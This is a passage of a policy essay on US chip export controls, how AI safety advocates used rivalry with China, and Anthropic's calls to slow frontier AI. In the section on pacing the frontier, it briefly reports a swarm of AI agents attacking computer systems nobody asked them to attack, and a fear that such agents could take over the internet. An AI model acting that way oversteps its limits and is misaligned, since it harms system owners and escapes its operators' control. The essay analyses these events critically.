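Trump's officials were at first stricter than Biden's towards China itself. In April 2025 they banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. They changed their minds in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which has roughly six times the H20's processing power, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. The Commerce Department published the rule for H200 sales in January 2026 and granted licences in May.

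### A different way to win

The administration still spoke of a race when it justified these sales, but it defined winning differently. David Sacks said that America would win if the world ran on its technology. In July 2025 Trump signed an order to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips to applications. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC that month that the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology.

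A serious argument supports this. Programmers write software for Nvidia's chips using a system called CUDA. CSIS explained in 2022 that anyone who abandons Nvidia must spend heavily to re-solve many hard problems that CUDA already solves for free. Every Chinese engineer who keeps using CUDA is one fewer customer for Huawei. At the December 2026 hearing described below, Jensen Huang still argued that American companies should be free to sell older generations of chips abroad wherever the government permits it (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Senator Katie Britt called his position "totally unacceptable".

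Each advanced chip Nvidia sells to China is a small loss if winning the race means building AGI first, but a small gain if it means market share. Safety advocates who had defended the controls as a way to stay ahead now had to argue about what "ahead" meant. If they had argued from the risk of misuse, they would not have needed to revise their case, though it might have had little effect on these officials anyway.

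The new definition may also have been partly an excuse for the sales. The government was collecting a share of the revenue, Huang had become close to Trump, and Washington and Beijing were negotiating over trade. If those were the real reasons for the sales, no argument from safety advocates would have prevented them.

The change was also smaller than it sounds, because the administration never approved sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200. A White House spokesperson told Newsweek in December 2026 that America's most advanced chips must go to American companies. Selling China chips from one generation back looks a lot like the policy Sullivan had abandoned, which was to keep only a modest lead.

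The sales have so far done little to make China dependent. Nvidia reported that H200 sales in China made up less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Beijing had discouraged Chinese companies from buying H20s the year before, and seems not to have wanted the addiction Lutnick described.

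### Congress and the Nvidia scandal

Most of Congress kept to the older definition. In 2025 the Senate passed a version of the annual defence authorisation act that included the Gain AI Act, which would have made chip companies serve American buyers before Chinese ones. Nvidia lobbied against the measure with White House support, and negotiators removed it from the final text. In 2026 its sponsor, the Republican senator Jim Banks, tried again with a different bill, and colleagues in both parties introduced others.

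| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad |
| Match Act | Give allies 150 days to match American limits on chipmaking equipment, after which American rules would apply to their companies |
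| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in data centres outside China |

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. By July, Senate leaders had agreed to include it, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, in a package of amendments to the defence bill. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, wrote to congressional leaders to oppose the bills. Anthropic was the notable exception to this opposition among the big AI companies, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has defended chip controls in several essays.

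Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington non-profit that campaigns for various AI safeguards, also supported the bills. Its spokesman, Chris MacKenzie, made a purely political case to Reuters, which appears in The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (2026). He said the White House was the remaining hurdle, and that siding with Nvidia against Congress would now hurt it politically.

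He was speaking in November 2026, in the first days of a scandal. Jensen Huang had confirmed a relationship with Alice Huang, a businesswoman whom American officials suspect of spying for China. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips and that the American government suspects of helping China obtain restricted ones. Beijing denies that she is a spy, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Jensen Huang resigned on November 12. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) reports that the board took him back on November 23 and that Trump claimed credit. The Justice Department says it has no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia.

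On December 3, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he had never had any sign of a link between Alice Huang and Chinese intelligence, and that he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. But he said he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Until federal prosecutors brought smuggling charges in 2025, he and Nvidia had argued that this wasn't happening.

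The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, announced his support for the chip bills the same day. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report that he had never done so before. The bills needed only his approval to enter the final defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Three of the four bills are going in under their own names. The aim of the fourth survives at least in part, because the AI Overwatch Act now also contains a provision against renting chips remotely. An earlier version of the Match Act would have forbidden companies such as the Dutch toolmaker ASML from servicing restricted machines in China. Negotiators softened it to require American permission instead.

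As of December 4, 2026, none of this was law. Leaders expected to release the text within days. Both chambers would then have to pass it, and Trump would have to sign it. Congress has passed a defence authorisation act every year for more than half a century, so passage looks likely, but the Gain AI Act got most of the way through Congress in 2025 and then failed.

The bills had broad support months before the scandal over a suspected spy, but the scandal seems to have made them harder to oppose. At the hearing, Banks reminded Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting his earlier bill, and asked how the company could now be in favour. Safety advocates had argued for chip controls for years, but the scandal brought the bills this close to passage.

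### Have the controls slowed China down?

The export controls have certainly made computing power scarcer in China. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China about 15 percent, although its data covered only a fraction of all such machines. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem and that money never had been. Nvidia makes millions of AI chips a year, while Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 that year.

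It is less clear how much this has held back Chinese models. Chinese developers have generally stayed within months of the Americans, as DeepSeek did with reasoning models. A shortage of chips limits how many experiments a company can run and how many customers it can serve, but it does much less to stop the company from learning how others have solved a problem or from distilling better models. Jack Clark of Anthropic argued in May 2025 that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had as much computing power as it wanted. This is plausible, but Anthropic competes with DeepSeek.

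Smuggling narrows the gap in computing power, though nobody knows by how much. In a 2025 report for CNAS, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Even that middle estimate would be a large addition to what Huawei could make. Chinese companies also rent chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, often legally. Reuters reported in November 2026 that some were trying to rent more because they feared new restrictions.

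The controls may also have helped to create the Chinese chip industry that their critics predicted. In 2022 China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, had only just begun mass production of 14-nanometre chips (a smaller number means a more advanced process), and CSIS read the rules as an attempt to put that production line out of business. Less than a year later Huawei was selling a phone with a 7-nanometre SMIC chip. Nvidia had about 95 percent of China's AI chip market in 2022, and in October 2025 Huang said its share had fallen to zero. He was arguing for permission to sell there, and the fall is weaker evidence than he suggested, since a sales ban naturally reduces the seller's share. The Chinese state had also been investing heavily in chips since 2014. But the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers who could not buy better chips elsewhere, which state money could not do.

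China has also retaliated. It restricted exports of critical minerals and rare earths, which American and allied manufacturers need for products ranging from cars to missiles. In the trade truce of autumn 2025, China suspended its newest rare-earth restrictions for a year, and in return the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. So export controls had become something to bargain with, which is a problem for anyone who regards them as a safeguard. Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that when the bills entered the Senate's defence package in July 2026, China's embassy in Washington told the United States to stop "blocking and hobbling Chinese companies".

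The Cairo Review describes a worse danger. If Beijing believed that American companies were close to AGI using chips made in Taiwan, it might move against the island in a way it would not otherwise have considered. This is speculation, but the calculation in the previous section counts such hostility as a harm, and nobody who calls the controls a safety measure has shown that the added lead outweighs it.

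The controls appear to have given the United States a large advantage in computing power and a lead of months in AI models. An official who cares about the military balance might find that well worth having. For a safety advocate, the lead matters only if someone uses the extra time to be careful, and the controls don't require American developers to do so.

### Could chip tracking support an agreement?

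Some safety advocates also like the Chip Security Act because it could help verify any future agreement between the United States and China to limit dangerous AI development. Each country would want proof that the other was complying, and both would need a way to find out where the world's AI chips are. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed checking such an agreement by tracking chips from the factory onwards, having them record traces of the training they do, and letting inspectors examine a sample. The act would create the first part of that system.

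One way to track a chip uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a code that only it can produce. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply four milliseconds after sending its message, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometres and can't be in China. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't speed it up to make the chip look closer. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and installs it in another device, so the chip has to resist tampering.

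Nvidia already has software, called Fleet Intelligence, that helps establish the identity and location of chips after they leave Nvidia's immediate customers. Days before the hearing, the company announced that it would require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use it. Huang conceded to the senators that not every customer or country would accept it.

The act falls well short of what an agreement would need. It covers only chips that go abroad, so Beijing would learn nothing from it about data centres in Texas, and it does not apply to chips that Huawei makes. Knowing where a chip is also doesn't reveal how it is used. A chip in a registered data centre could be answering customers' questions or training a model that breaks the agreement, and inspectors would need something like Shavit's training records to tell which. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip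 Security Act*, writing as a layperson who had read the House committee's version, notes that on-site inspections are only one of several methods the Commerce Department may choose, and that the text describes them as "periodic". Nuclear inspectors rely on short notice, because operators who know when an inspection is coming can move whatever they want to hide.

China has already reacted badly to the idea of tracking chips. In July 2025, two weeks after Washington agreed to let H20 sales resume, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained a "backdoor", citing American lawmakers' demands for tracking as grounds for suspicion. Nvidia denied it. In September 2026, American industry groups that opposed the Chip Security Act said it would reinforce "the perception that U.S. products and services cannot be trusted". The groups had a financial interest in opposing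 the act, but the regulator's behaviour suggests that their complaint had some merit.

Technology built for use against a rival can still help the two sides cooperate. The United States and the Soviet Union built spy satellites to find each other's missiles, and in their 1972 arms control agreements they promised not to interfere with each other's satellites, because both now relied on them to check the other's compliance. But each could observe the other's territory with its own satellites, while under the Chip Security Act one country would track chips to keep them away from the other. China would have more reason to trust a system that it had helped design and that also counted American chips. The longer the controls push Chinese companies towards Chinese chips, the smaller the share of China's computing that any American tracking system could cover.

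### Judging the case

Both sides of this debate now use the race premise against each other. In September 2026 Chuck Schumer accused Trump of giving China the technology "to win the AI race", while industry lobbyists warned that the chip bills would hand AI supremacy to America's competitors. Scott opened the December hearing by promising "a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

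The AI Overwatch Act would go further and put the premise into law. It would direct the Commerce Department to write an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy" for beating China, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Banks defended his bill by saying that the winner of the race "will determine the future of global military superiority". Americans for Responsible Innovation supports the bill. The group did not write that provision and may not like it, but would find it harder to tell Congress later that the idea of victory in AI makes little sense. By supporting the bill, safety advocates modestly entrenched a belief that was already strong.

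Elizabeth Warren's opening statement is evidence against narrowing, at least in her case, because she supported restricting both China and American companies. She said the country must rein in unlimited AI development and promised to fight for it in the next Congress. She then set the subject aside, saying that whatever people thought of regulation, nobody she had met wanted to "let the Chinese military use America's own AI technology against us".

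The history of compute governance, however, is consistent with the race argument having narrowed policy to measures aimed at China. In 2023 Biden ordered developers to tell the government about their largest training runs and share the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, and the diffusion framework, which controlled chip exports worldwide, lasted only four months. The controls aimed at China survived. But an administration that disliked regulation would probably have dropped the domestic rules even if nobody had talked about a race.

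The controls are a partly durable gain. A ban on selling China the most advanced chips has survived a change of president and a change in what winning the race means, unlike most AI policies of 2022 and 2023. But the ban covers less than it did. Under the 2022 rules China could not have bought anything like an H200, and the Trump administration loosened the limit without asking Congress. The AI Overwatch Act would take away some of the president's freedom to do this, but the guaranteed part of its ban lasts only 18 months. If Trump signed the act in December 2026, that period would end in June 2028, before the next president takes office.

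Chip tracking has a better chance of lasting. It would come with equipment, staff and companies that had paid to comply, all of which Pierson found help keep policies in place. It would also have uses unrelated to beating China.

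## Essays and company campaigns for a democratic lead in AI

Being ahead in AI doesn't make a country careful, so people who want an American lead for the sake of safety also need to explain why the winner would slow down when it mattered. The fullest attempts to do so have come from people who worked at AI companies or had just left them.

### The case for a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, until the company dismissed him in April 2024. That June he published a long series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he expected AI that could do any remote job by about 2027 and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, roughly a year later. Aschenbrenner (2024) also warned that American labs were handing their most important secrets to the Chinese Communist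 Party "on a silver platter". His chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* argues in five steps for a democratic lead in AI.

1. Superintelligence would decide wars. In the Gulf War of 1991, an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's lost 292 people and killed at least 20,000. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much, and might even let the leader destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before it could use them.
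2. China can catch up. It builds power stations much faster than the United States, can probably make adequate chips, and can steal the rest.
3. A dictatorship with superintelligence might never fall, because its soldiers and police would be machines that always obeyed.
4. A lead buys time for safety. Developers might have to stop for six months at a critical moment to work on alignment, which means getting AI to do what its developers intend. With a two-year lead they could afford to, and with a two-month lead they could not.
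5. No treaty would survive a close race, since either side could win by secretly breaking it. The United States should make sure of winning first, and then offer China safety rules, a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs.

The claim about time is what makes this an argument about safety, and it appeals to anyone who accepts the rest. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim about war. Aschenbrenner thinks it plausible that a lead of only months could be decisive. A president who believed that would find it very hard to give up six months, however large the lead looked, because nobody could be sure how far behind China really was.

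Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a less warlike version of the argument in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay mostly about curing diseases and ending poverty. Near the end he proposed an "entente", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chains, scale up AI quickly and keep chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use the resulting military superiority to pressure its adversaries, and offer them a share in AI's benefits, until they found it better to stop competing.

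Three months later, DeepSeek's success led many people to ask whether chip controls had failed. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei answered that the controls mattered more than ever. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. American companies would have those chips, but China might not. If China got them, both countries would have such AI, and China might pull ahead by directing more of its talent and money to military uses. If China didn't, the United States and its allies would have a temporary lead, which they might make lasting because AI can help build better AI.

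The essay doesn't mention slowing down. In January 2025, Amodei thought AI that builds AI might make a short lead last, but in September 2026 it was the first reason he gave for slowing down.

### Using rivalry to argue against a race

In a note to his chapter, Aschenbrenner writes that every government would have a big incentive to disable its enemy's data centres before the enemy pulled irreversibly ahead. He saw this as a reason to want a large lead. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang drew the opposite conclusion in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025).

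Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang were an unlikely trio. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which in 2023 organised a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Schmidt had chaired the commission that helped make the race official doctrine. Wang had told President Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 that America must win the AI war.

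"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence unopposed. If the rival kept control of it, everyone else would be at its mercy, and if the rival lost control, everyone might die. Other countries would therefore sabotage the project, first with spies and cyberattacks and, if those failed, by bombing data centres, which are large and hard to hide. Since each side can do this to the other, neither can expect to win by racing ahead. The paper calls this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and suggests making it more stable by, for example, building data centres away from cities and agreeing on how each side would interpret the other's actions.

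The comparison with nuclear weapons makes the idea look stronger than it is. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack that everyone can see. The paper's version requires a government to attack first, based on its spies' guess about what a rival is about to build. Satellites can detect little of the progress in algorithms, so a government might miss the moment to attack or wrongly believe it has come. Still, *Superintelligence Strategy* is useful evidence about competition framing, because it accepts that superintelligence would bring dominance but concludes that nobody should race for it. It also recommends chip tracking, guarded model weights and domestic chip factories, so an official can adopt most of its programme without giving up the rivalry.

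The four texts differ most in what would make the leader be careful.

| Text | Measures it supports | What would restrain the leader |
|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | Locked-down labs, data centres in America, work with the military, a deal with China after victory | The leader's own choice to spend part of its lead on alignment |
| *Machines of Loving Grace* | Secure supply chains, fast scaling, denial of chips, shared benefits for countries that join | Nothing specific |
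| *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* | Tighter and better enforced chip controls | Nothing specific |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Deterrence, chip tracking, guarded weights, chip factories at home | Fear of sabotage by rivals |

None of these essays relies on a law requiring American developers to test or delay a model. Amodei had supported testing requirements elsewhere, including before the Senate in 2023, so the omission doesn't mean he opposed them. But a reader who knew only the essays could reasonably think that safety policy meant keeping things from China.

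### The Commission's Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China, put AGI at the top of its annual recommendations. It asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would give the AI industry its highest priority rating for supplies.

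The case for blaming safety advocates begins with Aschenbrenner, who had predicted only five months earlier that the government would end up running an AGI project, which he compared to the building of the atomic bomb. His essays had reached Republican circles, and Ivanka Trump recommended them online that September. Trade commissions had not usually discussed AGI, which preoccupied AI companies and the people worried about them.

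But the resemblance is mostly in timing and vocabulary, and others had used the vocabulary before Aschenbrenner. Altman reportedly told intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" in 2017. The recommendation's most visible supporter was Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of Palantir, a defence software company. He hardly needed a safety researcher to convince him that China was dangerous. He told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, and suggested faster permits for data centres as one way to help American companies. The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the Commission's report for evidence that China's government was running such a race and found none.

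The commissioners' omissions are better evidence of whether they took the idea from Aschenbrenner. His plan depended on securing the labs and using part of the lead to work on alignment, and their recommendation included neither. If they did take the idea from him, they kept the race and dropped the safety measures, as critics of competition framing predict. It seems likelier that the race premise already had enough support without him, though he may have made AGI sound less like science fiction to people already looking for a way to beat China.

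Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang attacked the proposal by name four months later, arguing that a project on that scale would be impossible to hide and would invite sabotage. Congress did not take up the proposal in the following year. Trump's November 2025 order launching the Genesis Mission still likened the mission's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, although the mission is a plan for using AI in scientific research, not a programme to build AGI.

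### The dispute among safety advocates

The socialist magazine Jacobin made the charge from outside in *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it has supplied many of AI safety's researchers and much of its money. The article accuses the Biden White House of giving the movement's think tanks ready access, which they used to cast AI as a new arms race. It names CSET as the apparent author of the 2022 chip controls. Like the Cairo Review, it relies on careers and grants, which are better evidence of influence than of motive.

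In August 2023 the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that China was preserving its access to chips by smuggling them, buying ones just under the legal limit and investing in its own industry. An AI safety researcher wrote to ask who this "China" was. He argued that smugglers, private companies and ministries had each done some of these things for their own reasons, and that describing them as a single plan encouraged readers to think in terms of us and them. When he posted his letter on the Effective Altruism Forum, some commenters agreed that people imagine far more coordination abroad than they would at home. Others defended the shorthand, arguing that it matters where the best AI is because companies pay taxes in their own country, obey its laws and might one day be taken over by its government.

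The sharper attacks came after Aschenbrenner's essays. *Against Aschenbrenner* applies securitization theory to them and argues that he was helping to create the world he claimed to describe. It draws on Nathan Sears's finding that twentieth-century governments repeatedly failed to deal with threats to all of humanity because the narrative of a threat to the nation prevailed. In October 2024, Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, criticized Amodei's plan in *The AGI Entente Delusion*. He argued that the entente would harm American security whatever one thought of China, because nobody yet knew how to control AGI. He wrote that the winner of an arms race is better off than the loser, but that both sides would lose this race if either finished it.

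Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, make the starkest version of the same objection. Their website answers "No" when asked whether it is smarter to rush ahead and make sure the good guys have the lead. They think alignment would ordinarily take a lot of trial and error, and that superintelligence leaves no room for error. If they are right, two extra years would be nearly worthless, and it would hardly matter which country's engineers failed.

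*Against Racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, two of the three philosophers who wrote the paper on the triple risk of a race, relies on less pessimistic assumptions. They argue that racing is a bad bet even for a country that cares only about itself. It raises the risk of nuclear instability and leaves safety researchers too little time, and being first to AGI might not allow a country to dominate the others. Cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence, would secure most of the benefits at much less risk.

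Supporters of a democratic lead reply that it provides time, which would otherwise go to somebody worse. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites a government test in which a DeepSeek model, given a common jailbreak, complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. Chinese labs also often release their models' weights, which lets anyone remove the safeguards. If an American company is only weeks ahead of such a competitor, it will feel pressure to skip its own tests.

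These differences are real, but they matter more for misuse than for loss of control, where nobody has a good record. The disagreement is about whether extra time would be enough to solve alignment, and whether a leader would take that time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a leader would, and the essays arguing for a lead give them little reason to think otherwise.

Jacobin's charge of hawkishness fits one wing of the safety movement, the one that officials listened to. Some advocates in Washington and in the companies were clearly hawkish. Others spent the same years asking for a pause, and prominent Chinese scientists signed the 2023 statement on extinction, which didn't mention any country. Some safety researchers have since drafted a treaty against building superintelligence, and they openly admit that it would mean giving up America's technological lead.

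### Anthropic's limits for the Pentagon

Anthropic has appealed to rivalry with China longer and more publicly than any other group concerned with AI safety. Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on the 2022 export controls in the Biden White House, became its head of national security policy. In December 2025, Chhabra (2025) told senators that the Biden administration had not acted quickly or decisively enough to extend America's lead. He also pointed out that Anthropic had stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world.

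In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei also asked for limits on democracies, arguing that they should use AI only in ways that would not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. The Decoder treats this demand as the centre of the essay and quotes critics who were unimpressed, given Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract.

The Defense Department wanted its contract with Anthropic to allow any lawful use of Claude, the company's AI model. Anthropic refused to drop two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. In a public statement in February 2026, Amodei defended the refusal partly by citing the company's record on China. He said it had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue to keep Claude from firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and had campaigned for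 controls on chip exports.

It made no visible difference. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and moved to designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. A federal judge in California blocked the measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related designation.

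In a January memo on AI strategy, Hegseth had already told his department to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed the risks of imperfect alignment. The memo shows an official using the race to set safety aside, which is close to the evidence that critics of competition framing would need, but nothing suggests that he learned to think this way from Anthropic. The episode does show that years of arguing for an American lead earned the company no goodwill from the officials who cared most about having one.

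Anthropic's technology may have won it more than its campaigning did. In April 2026 the company withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was so good at finding flaws in software. By June, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic's models were increasingly central to national security and the company was urging its rivals to accept a form of arms control. The government also briefly restricted foreign access to those models, as Anthropic had wanted it to do with chips. Jacob Helberg, now an undersecretary of state, defended the restrictions to Seth (2026) of the South China Morning Post as a way to protect infrastructure.

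### From extending the lead to slowing down

In its May paper, Anthropic asked Washington to tighten chip controls, stop Chinese labs from distilling American models and speed up the adoption of AI in democracies. It wrote that these steps, done well, might "lock in a 12-24 month lead". The company also supported safety talks with Chinese experts, which it thought would go best when the United States was far ahead. It warned that the word "race" falsely suggests a finish line, but went on to describe the competition as largely a race for computing power.

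Chhabra repeated the call at the Aspen Security Forum in July. He put the American lead at six to nine months and said it would have been 12 to 18 months without distillation, as Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. The estimate had hardly changed since January 2025, when Amodei judged DeepSeek's model to be close to American models seven to ten months older.

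That same month, *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway* (Constantin, 2026) described the company as alone in nearly every policy dispute, from open weights to the Pentagon.

Then in September Amodei called for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. He proposed three steps:

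- Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, with ways to check compliance.

Amodei hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" for work on alignment without giving up America's lead. This is difficult on his company's own figures. If American developers reached every new level of capability a year later than they otherwise would, while China carried on as before, a lead of six to nine months would become a deficit of three to six months. A lead of 12 to 24 months would just about cover the delay. He therefore paired the slowdown with measures against China that he thought would "widen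 America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", in a passage quoted by Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

This calculation may be too pessimistic. Chhabra says that virtually all of China's leading labs distill American models, and a follower that learns by copying slows down when the leader does. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, adds that the real American advantage is in computing power, about nine to one. As AI takes over more of the research, that also becomes an advantage in researchers, so the US could slow down now and speed up later. Parrack also considers what would happen if the chip controls failed during a slowdown. This is the weak point of the approach, because it makes American caution depend on a policy that Trump had already loosened once.

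Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, raises a deeper problem in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he points out that Amodei claims, in a single essay, both that AI may escape human control and that America must have more of it than China. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that Washington will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances. Amodei could answer that this risk is why he also wants to slow down. That answer works only if the American lead is large enough to allow a slowdown, and Bauschard also asks how China would respond to a lead that large.

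### More room to ask for restraint, or less?

Arguing from rivalry probably made it easier for Anthropic to ask for a slowdown without sounding naive, because nobody could say that Amodei had forgotten about China. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. The White House later endorsed similar steps in an accord with the industry. But a simpler explanation for the change of mood is that AI agents had started breaking into things. In 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter about being able to pace AI development, which thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, called the most important in years. The opening he quotes is about how fast AI research might become once companies automate it.

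In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that transparency laws, chip controls and the collection of data on jobs were not enough but had earlier "felt like all that was possible". Chip controls are by far the most forceful of the three, and they restrict China. It is hard to know whether safety advocates asked for little at home because little was possible, or whether asking mainly for measures against China helped to limit what was possible.

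The argument has also done harm abroad, because global coordination needs Beijing's cooperation and Beijing focused on the call for chip controls. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, criticizes the May paper for calling for tougher measures instead of dialogue. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), from ABC News, reports that China's foreign ministry criticized the September essay within two days of its publication. Chinese officials would object to chip controls whoever proposed them, but Amodei had made it easy for them to present a slowdown as a trick to keep China behind, just when he needed them to take the idea seriously.

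Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) still rules out a pause, partly to keep authoritarian states from building AI first, and still supports talks with China while "holding the line on export controls". It adds a list of principles for a law that would bind American companies, including audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself, none of which follows from wanting to beat China. Meanwhile, an independent group estimated that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

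The company's December paper, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), is about how to set such limits. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested that labs agree on thresholds for pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but warned that pretraining loss doesn't measure the effects of the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A lab could therefore make its models far more capable without crossing a threshold.

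Limits like these would restrain American labs, while Amodei's plan still relies on chip controls to hold back Chinese ones. In January 2025 Amodei guessed that better algorithms and other efficiency gains were cutting the cost of training a model of a given ability by about three quarters each year. In May 2026 his company told Washington that most gains had historically come from using more computing power. Both statements can be true, since finding better algorithms takes many chips. But algorithms spread across borders more easily than chips do, so the more progress depends on them, the less a chip ban can guarantee the lead that is supposed to make caution possible.

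Pachocki's condition for going further is that a lab understands its own models. That condition would still apply if an official redefined winning or made peace with China. For now, though, only the labs' own promises would hold them to it.

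## The US AI Safety Institute and the 2025 AI Action Plan

If a lab promised to go no further until it understood its own models, someone outside the lab would have to check that it kept the promise. In the United States, the obvious candidate is a small office in the Commerce Department that tests frontier AI. President Biden's officials founded it to work on AI safety. President Trump's officials kept it but renamed it twice and changed its purpose. If framing AI as a competition with China narrows policy, the work this office stopped doing should show the effect.

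### The institute under Biden

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during a British summit on AI safety. It put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that writes mostly voluntary technical standards. Elizabeth Kelly became director in February 2024, and the institute's initial budget was $10 million, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety advocate who had led alignment research at OpenAI, became head of AI safety.

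The institute's mandate was broad. The Commerce Department wanted standards for testing models and for identifying content made by AI. More than 280 organisations joined a consortium to help, and their agreement with NIST also covered fairness, including ways to find and fix models that discriminate by race, sex, age or wealth.

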